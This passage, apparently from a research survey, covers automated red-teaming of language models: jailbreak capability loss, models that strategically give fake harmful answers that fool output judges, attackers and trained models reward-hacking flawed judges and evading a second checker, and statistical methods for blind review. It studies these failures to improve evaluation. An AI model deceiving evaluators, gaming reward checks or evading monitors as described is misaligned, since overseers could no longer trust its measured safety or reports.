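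The danger of a jailbroken model depends more on the accuracy it keeps than on the share it loses. With a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without one on all five sets. Even on CloningScenarios, where it lost a quarter of its accuracy, it scored 73.2%, compared with 57.6% for Haiku 4.5 without a jailbreak. An adversary can choose the jailbreak that reduces accuracy the least, so the average loss across all 28 overstates the protection. Most of the 28 can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, but Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger evasion need not reduce capability. They recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making models much less capable when arguing that their models are safe.

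Jailbreaks reduced capability more in a preliminary test of longer tasks. A version of Opus 4.6 trained to comply with all requests worked as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology problems. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with individual losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model lost 8–15% on the question sets. This fits the idea that a burden on reasoning adds up over many steps. But Zhu and colleagues had to make their own adaptations of the jailbreaks for agents, and the agents followed the adapted instructions only part of the time, so a more skilled adversary might lose much less.

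The low figures also call for caution. Five of the ten ways of asking use a second message that lists the possible answers in plain text, which may help a model that understood only part of the question. A real harmful request comes with no such list. All the models belong to one family. The questions are harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assume that losses on them carry over to harmful questions. That assumption is doubtful if a target gives deliberately faulty answers only to dangerous requests.

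### Answers that are wrong on purpose

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that frontier models can come to prefer replies that sound harmful but contain subtle errors or are otherwise harmless in practice, even when they could refuse. This tendency varied unpredictably between models of the same family, with no apparent cause, but more capable models wrote more convincing fake replies.

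These replies fooled every judge tested that reads only the output. Scorers like StrongREJECT are particularly vulnerable because they reward specific, convincing replies, and a good fake is both. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 replies from the same data, all from models that had chosen the dishonest option in a multiple-choice test. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. A plain prompted judge counted 57.8%, or 57.1% with web search.

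Wu and colleagues did not check whether each reply was wrong. A model trying to write a faulty answer may write a correct one by mistake, especially if it is not very capable, so some of StrongREJECT's verdicts may have been right. The 95.5% is best read as the rate at which StrongREJECT accepts replies that were meant to be useless.

Their own scorer, SEAV, is meant to check correctness directly. It splits a reply into steps, looks up each step on the web, works out which steps depend on others and checks that they come in a workable order. It still accepted 42.2% of the 154 replies. On three of four earlier benchmarks, SEAV rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the replies that had been labelled as successes. Some of those rejections could be mistakes, since correct information on a dangerous subject may be hard to find by web search.

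Some scorers' verdicts depend little on whether a procedure would work. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps of 137 ordinary how-to guides so that at least one step came before another it depended on. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the guides it had accepted in their original order, while SEAV changed its verdict on 61.0%. The plain judge changed its verdict on 71.9%, but it also changed 26.6% of its verdicts when the new order was valid, so some of its changes were due to inconsistency.

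A fake reply earns an automated attacker a reward it shouldn't get, so training on the judge's score favours attacks that provoke fake replies. Panfilov and colleagues compared this effect to a *honeypot*, a decoy that security engineers set up to occupy intruders. They found that the effect noticeably obscured the results of existing jailbreak attacks.

Developers may also want attacks that get through to elicit little capability. *Training with Honeypots* investigates whether models can be made to respond to successful attacks mostly with replies that automated judges flag as harmful but that have little practical use. If the method works, the measured attack success rate could stay high while real danger falls, and a red team would need another measure to see the improvement.

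One such measure may be available to developers who can inspect the model, but not to outside testers who see only its text. Panfilov and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes reliably detected dishonest replies that the output-based judges missed.

### What a reward for ending the refusal selects

The tax and the success rate combine into one number, the expected share of the target's normal capability that an attack yields. If the attack ends the refusal with probability b, and the target then keeps a fraction k of its normal capability, this share is b × k. Two hypothetical attacks show why this matters for training.

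| Attack | Ends the refusal (b) | Capability kept (k) | Non-refusal reward | Yield (b × k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| B | 50% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.475 |

Attack B yields five times as much capability as A, but A scores much higher under a reward for ending the refusal. Potential-based shaping would preserve that ranking. To yield as much capability as B, A would have to preserve at least half of the target's capability.

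A score with StrongREJECT's form does better if its quality grades track k. It multiplies willingness by quality, so its average over many attempts has the same structure as b × k. But the multiplication doesn't help if the judge gives high grades to wrong answers that are fluent and convincing. If A's wrong answers earn an average quality grade of 0.9, A scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, while B scores only 0.50 even with perfect quality grades.

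The gap widens if the adversary can repeat the attack until the target answers, which is feasible because refusals are easy to recognise. With up to five independent attempts, B ends the refusal 97% of the time and yields 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92. A almost always gets an answer, but its yield rises only from 0.095 to 0.10, because the answers are still bad and an adversary who can't check them can't pick out the good ones.

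A non-refusal reward also provides no training signal once refusals become rare. If every attack in a group ends the refusal, the update is zero, as it is when every attack fails. An attack that gets 408 has no advantage over one that gets 398, so nothing in the reward stops the attacker from drifting towards attacks that garble the task.

### What remains uncertain for trained attackers

Most of the attacks in these studies did not come from reinforcement learning. People wrote many by hand. Others apply a fixed encoding or translation, or search for a working prompt without updating an attacker model's weights. The measured taxes therefore don't show how much capability a target model would lose when jailbroken by a trained attacker.

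PAIR and TAP are the attacks most similar to a trained attacker, because in both a language model writes the attacks and a judge's verdict guides the search. They also had the highest jailbreak taxes on grade-school mathematics when tested on LLaMA 3.1 70B. If the same thing happens in training, an attacker rewarded by a judge that only looks for compliance could learn to elicit fluent nonsense. But those tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, as both attacker and judge, and a stronger attacker may be better at leaving the question intact.

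The reward could also lower the jailbreak tax. A rubric like GPT-Red's, which grades how harmful the answer is, should favour attacks that preserve the task, if the judge can recognise a good answer. The tax may then depend more on the judge's expertise than on the training method. It may also change during training, because each update changes the attacks, so a low tax early on doesn't guarantee a low tax for the final attacker.

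If an attack on an agent aims for a single forbidden tool call, it has achieved its goal if the log contains that call with the right arguments. But if the goal takes many steps, the agent can start the forbidden work and do it badly. The 40% average loss in Zhu and colleagues' preliminary test suggests that this could be common.

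## Checking that a higher reward means a stronger attack

Errors in judging, off-target replies and empty jailbreaks can all raise an attacker's reward without making its attacks stronger. Liu and colleagues, who tested guardrails for financial services at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, name three properties a reward needs. *Informativeness* means it distinguishes stronger attacks from weaker ones. *Reward validity* means it reflects a verified outcome rather than a fault in the testing software. *Goal integrity* means it is earned by success at the selected goal rather than by some other misbehaviour.

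A reward can separate attacks clearly and still lack the other two properties. Suppose twelve attacks try to get a target to work through 17 × 24, and a judge scores each reply by how much working it shows. One attack scores 0.9 because the target worked through 12 × 12 instead. Another scores 0.8 because a fault had switched off the guardrail. The rest score between 0 and 0.5. The rewards vary enough to train the attacker, but the first success is off target and the second is no evidence that the attack can beat a working guardrail.

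Software can measure how much the rewards in a group vary, and Liu and colleagues drop groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001. Checking validity and goal integrity requires evidence from outside the reward.

### Partial credit and failed measurements

Some applications have a filter that blocks a request before the model sees it. If a blocked request and a refusal both earned a reward of 0, the attacker could not learn to get past the filter. Liu and colleagues therefore describe a reward of 0 for a blocked request and an intermediate reward for an attack that passes the filter and gets a reply. The intermediate reward changes a failed attempt's total reward, so a group-relative update does not cancel it as it would cancel potential-based shaping.

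Like other bonuses, credit for passing the filter can also give a weaker attack a higher reward. If passing earns 0.3, an attack that always passes but never gets further earns more on average than one that fully succeeds a quarter of the time and is otherwise blocked. The paper does not measure the effect of this credit, because its targets check replies instead of requests.

An empty reply or an unreadable verdict from the judge earns a reward of 0, so a technical fault cannot count as a win. The software then removes the attempt from the update, because the attack might have worked, and leaving its 0 in the group would train the attacker to avoid it.

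### Attacks that leave out the hard part

In one of the bank's tasks, the attacker has to write a text that contains a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, and a detector tries to find it. The reward rises with the detector's confidence that the text contains no personal information. An attacker can get a high reward by omitting the number or changing a digit, so the software has to check that the text contains the exact number.

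The training loop checks this with a direct text match, which can also reject a number that has been altered but is still recognisable. Liu and colleagues used 800 cases from the attacker to compare other ways of checking. Claude Opus 4.8 is a general-purpose model from Anthropic, and Jev is the commercial judge described earlier.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Present values missed | Absent values accepted |
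|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 97.3% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Text recognition plus matching | 88.0% | 19.0% | 5.0% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on present values and the accuracy on absent ones. For Jev, it is (97.0 + 97.5)/2 = 97.25. A missed value denies the attacker a reward it deserved, and an absent value accepted as present gives it an undeserved one.

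These error rates were measured on a fixed set of attacks and, like a judge's error rates, could rise if the attacker learns to trigger the errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on imperfect automatic checkers, describes an arithmetic experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". A model trained against this checker ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained against a correct one. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

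### False wins from a judge that knew the goal

The bank's main judge for conversations was Opus 4.8. The policy-specific scorers received the selected goal and its success criterion, and had a rule to reject breaks that came from an unrelated failure, but some off-target breaks were still credited. Liu and colleagues collected 274 credited breaks in which the judge's explanation suggested a mismatch with the goal. One author read the goal, criterion and reply for each and found that none of the attacks had achieved its goal.

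Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false wins (81.4%). Some of these rejections reflect strictness, since Jev also rejected about a third of Opus's credited breaks in a general sample. The much higher rate on the false wins suggests that Jev detects some cases where credit was given for the wrong goal. But the set contains no real successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

The 274 cases prove that the errors exist, but not how common they are. Errors with a convincing explanation would not have made the list, and there was only one reviewer, so disagreement between reviewers could not be measured. The team also did not retrain the attacker with Jev as its judge, so the effect on the attacks is unknown.

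False wins could also distort the choice of goals in this loop. The software unlocks less specific goals as wins accumulate, and it may generate a goal again after an off-target success. The attacker could then move on to harder goals before it has mastered the easier ones, or keep returning to a goal where it is rewarded for the wrong thing.

### Why 92% agreement is not 92% accuracy

Liu and colleagues also trained Laya, a small open model, to imitate Opus's verdicts. It agreed with Opus on 92.3% of 6,038 held-out turns. Laya learned from Opus's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts, so both may be wrong on some of the turns where they agree.

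Suppose Opus is right 90% of the time, and a model that imitates it agrees with its verdicts 92% of the time. The imitating model could be right as much as 98% of the time, if it disagrees only when Opus is wrong, or as little as 82%, if it disagrees only when Opus is right. A judge that was always right would agree with Opus only 90% of the time, so it would score lower on agreement than the imitating model.

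Agreement with Opus also depends on the share of successes in the test. Laya's precision and detection rate imply that Opus credited about 21% of the turns in its sample, so a model that never credited anything would have agreed 79% of the time. Jev agreed 80.3% of the time, but its figures imply that Opus credited about 58% of the turns in its sample. With the same error rates on a sample with Laya's share of successes, Jev would also have agreed about 92% of the time.

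### A second judge and blind reviewers

The attacker that Guo and colleagues trained also scored well under a second judge. Padmakumar and colleagues used different scorers for testing than for training too, but their results were less reassuring. A large judge model rated 85% of the trained attacker's attempts as successful on the kinds of goal used in training, up from 34% before training. Rule-based detectors rated 29% as successful on new kinds of goal, up from 21%.

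Training added 51 points by one measure and 8 by the other, but the two measurements used different goals and different scorers. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to run both scorers on both sets of goals, where suitable detectors exist. The large judge also applied rubrics generated the same way as the training rubrics, so a flaw in the rubrics could have inflated both the reward and the test result.

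Rule-based detectors also have weaknesses. In an earlier experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker directly on a detector for malicious code that only checked whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a script. For some of the new goals, the automatically written instructions had drifted from the original goal, so the attacker pursued something different from what the detector checked for, and the success rate was 0.

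Several judges can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models provided only about as much independent evidence as two. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three judges from different developers checked the rubric items that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. An item counted as wrongly credited only if all three rejected it. The share of wrongly credited items rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

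Using a stronger judge during training did not make up for omissions in the rubrics. Judges that applied the rubrics still preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without rubrics preferred the original model's. A red team could make the same comparison by having one judge apply the rubric and another decide only whether the reply achieved the attack's goal.

People are less likely than a second language model to share the judge's mistakes, provided they review the replies without seeing the judge's score or knowing which training round produced the attack. The sample should include replies that the judge rejected, so that reviewers do not expect one answer. Every case in the bank's review was already under suspicion, which may have influenced the reviewer. If two people rate each reply separately, the tester can measure how often they disagree.

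Reviewing replies throughout training may let the tester fix the judge before the attacker adapts to its errors. But reviewers can read only a small sample, so they may miss rare problems, and those without expertise may accept a fluent answer that is wrong.

### Controls with a known outcome

Sending the same requests without an attack shows how much the attack adds. The comparison is fair only if the requests with and without the attack get the same number of attempts, the same settings and the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 published "harmful" requests unchanged to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with a setting that makes replies highly random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best attack had reached 88% and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, but many of those attacks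 may have added little beyond what repeating the unchanged request achieves.

A high success rate without an attack can also mean that the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that clearly broke no rule. Testing the requests without an attack can also miss judging errors that occur only under attack, because some attacks confuse the target into producing text that judges wrongly flag.

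A model that complies without a jailbreak can be used both to check the judge and to measure how much an attack reduces the target's ability. The tester sends it the plain requests and has the judge score the replies. Low scores mean that the judge misses real successes or that the model can't do the task, and either would make the reward for that goal hard to interpret. However, the model may differ in ability from the target, and it won't reproduce the target's deliberate errors.

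Tasks with known answers test the judge and the target together. The tester makes the target refuse arithmetic and hides problems such as 17 × 24 among the attacker's other goals. Software can then check every answer to these problems that the judge credits. The problems need to be hidden because an attacker that recognises them could learn to keep the question intact for arithmetic and garble it for other goals. Even when they are well hidden, the test can't detect faulty answers that the target gives only to dangerous questions.

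Researchers can also test a verifier on its own, using cases whose answers they already know. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, changes correct sequences of actions in ways known to keep or destroy their correctness, then checks whether the verifier judges them correctly. Such tests cover only the errors that someone thought of. When *Gaia2* used an early version of its verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the verifier and produced false successes. Adding a check on the style of the actions fixed the problem.

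### The risk of letting the target grade itself

Padmakumar and colleagues found that using the target as the training judge was generally more effective than using Qwen3-8B for every target. It also means the tester needs no extra model. But the benefit may have come from using a larger judge. The two options were the same when Qwen3-8B was the target, and the other two targets were larger models, so the comparison does not show that targets are especially good at judging themselves.

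A target that grades its own replies may also misjudge those it gives to inputs that confuse it, a risk that a separate judge reduces. Chouldechova and colleagues mention evidence that judges favour their own text, which could make a target overrate its compliance or overlook the harm in it.

Comparisons between targets become unreliable too, because each target has different error rates as a judge. If the target also trains against the attacker, the judge changes during training. A rising reward could then mean that the attacks have improved or that the target now grades more leniently. A tester who uses the target as the judge in training can avoid the worst of these problems by measuring success with a fixed, separate judge.

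### Penalties for flagged reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. One response is to check each apparent success again and withhold the reward if the check finds a hack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this for programming tasks, where a judge examines solutions that pass the tests and any it classifies as successful hacks get zero reward. Other judges look for faulty tasks and graders, for instance when every attempt at a task has failed.

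Giving flagged wins zero reward may not be enough to make real successes more rewarding than false ones. Suppose a second judge catches 81% of false wins, close to Jev's rate on the 274 cases, but also wrongly rejects a third of real successes. Attack A succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, while attack B always produces a false win. If flagged wins earn 0 and unflagged wins earn 1, B has an expected reward of 0.19 and A only 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.03.

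With a penalty of P for each flagged win, the expected rewards are

A: 0.05 × (2/3 − P/3)

B: 0.19 − 0.81P

A gets a higher reward once the penalty P exceeds about 0.2. But if P exceeds 2, a real success has a negative expected reward, so the attacker learns to fail. The penalty helps between these two limits, but the tester must estimate both error rates to find them.

Removing flagged wins from the update would work less well than penalizing them. The 19% of B's false wins that go unflagged would still earn a reward of 1, with no penalties to offset them. Removal suits a technical fault, where the tester doesn't know whether the attack worked, but a confirmed hack should be penalized.

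A penalty can also teach the attacker to evade the second judge. If all twelve attacks in a group are false wins and the judge catches ten, the two that escaped have the highest rewards, so the update reinforces whatever helped them escape. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave attempts less training credit when the model's internal activity resembled cheating. This reduced the share of attempts that cheated from 99.9% to 24.9% but did not eliminate cheating. Once the second judge affects the reward, it is no longer an independent check, so the tester needs a different check to measure the result.

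### How many replies to review

Suppose reviewers read 100 randomly chosen replies that the judge counted as successes, and confirm 60. The share of all judged successes that are real is probably near 60%, but another sample would have given a somewhat different number. With p for the confirmed share, n for the number of replies and z = 1.96, the *Wilson interval* gives a 95% range:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

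If reviewers confirm 60 of 100, the 95% Wilson interval for the confirmation rate is (0.619 ± 0.098)/1.038, or about 50% to 69%. If they confirm 15 of 25, the interval is 41% to 77%, and if they confirm 240 of 400, it is 55% to 65%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many reviews.

Comparing two versions of an attacker takes more reviews than evaluating one. If reviewers confirm 70 of 100 reported successes from one version and 60 of 100 from a later one, the drop of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it may be due to chance. The tester needs to review about 350 reported successes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 70% to 60%.

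These calculations assume that the replies are independent, but twelve attacks on one goal may all exploit the same judging error. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight attempts at the same problem, although problem difficulty may explain part of it. If confirmations were equally correlated and the tester reviewed eight replies per goal, 100 reviews would carry about as much information as 21 independent ones (100/(1 + 7 × 0.53)). Taking one reply from each of 100 goals avoids this loss.

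Reviewers who read only the attempts the judge credited can't estimate how many successes it missed. Suppose the judge credits 200 of 1,000 attempts and reviewers confirm 60% of them, so about 120 are real. The reviewers also read 100 of the 800 rejected replies and find five real successes. That suggests the judge missed about 40 in total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 90. The sample of rejected replies matters more than the review of credited ones when the judge rejects most of an attacker's real successes.

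### Where reward and confirmed success part ways

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models to answer medical questions. Every 20 steps, the judge used in training and a stronger model from a different developer both graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%.

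Yang and colleagues look for the point where the stronger judge's score starts to fall, regardless of the size of the gap between the two judges. A training judge that is always 30 points too generous produces a large gap throughout, but it cannot make the stronger judge's score fall. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes, so they also examine which rubric items the training judge wrongly credited and how the answers changed. For an attacker, blind reviews of attacks from before and after the turning point would serve the same purpose.

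Training reward is a poor basis for this comparison. In the bank's loop, goals become less specific as the attacker wins, so the attacker could improve while its reward stays flat. The tester should run saved versions of the attacker on the same held-out goals, against a frozen copy of the target. In the made-up example below, reviewers read 100 attacks from each version that the judge had marked as successes. The last column multiplies the judge's success rate by the share that reviewers confirmed, and its ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the reviews.

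| Training round | Judged success rate | Confirmed by reviewers | Confirmed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90 of 100 | 9% (8–9%) |
| 20 | 25% | 88 of 100 | 22% (20–23%) |
| 30 | 40% | 75 of 100 | 30% (26–33%) |
| 40 | 55% | 52 of 100 | 29% (23–34%) |
| 50 | 70% | 35 of 100 | 25% (18–31%) |

The judged rate keeps rising, but the confirmed rate stops rising after round 30. Gupta and Joshi call this a *plateau* if real performance stalls while the reward rises, and *divergence* if real performance falls. The last three ranges overlap, so the example shows at least a plateau. Establishing a decline would take more reviews of rounds 30 and 50. In the meantime, the tester can return to the attacker from round 30 and find out what the judge has been crediting since then.

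A short run may end before the reward and the attack's actual strength diverge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to study when training exploits them. Gupta and Joshi report that models exploited six of the eight planted biases, taking between 68 and 478 steps to do so. A judge that still looks sound after 100 steps may have a flaw that the attacker has not yet found.
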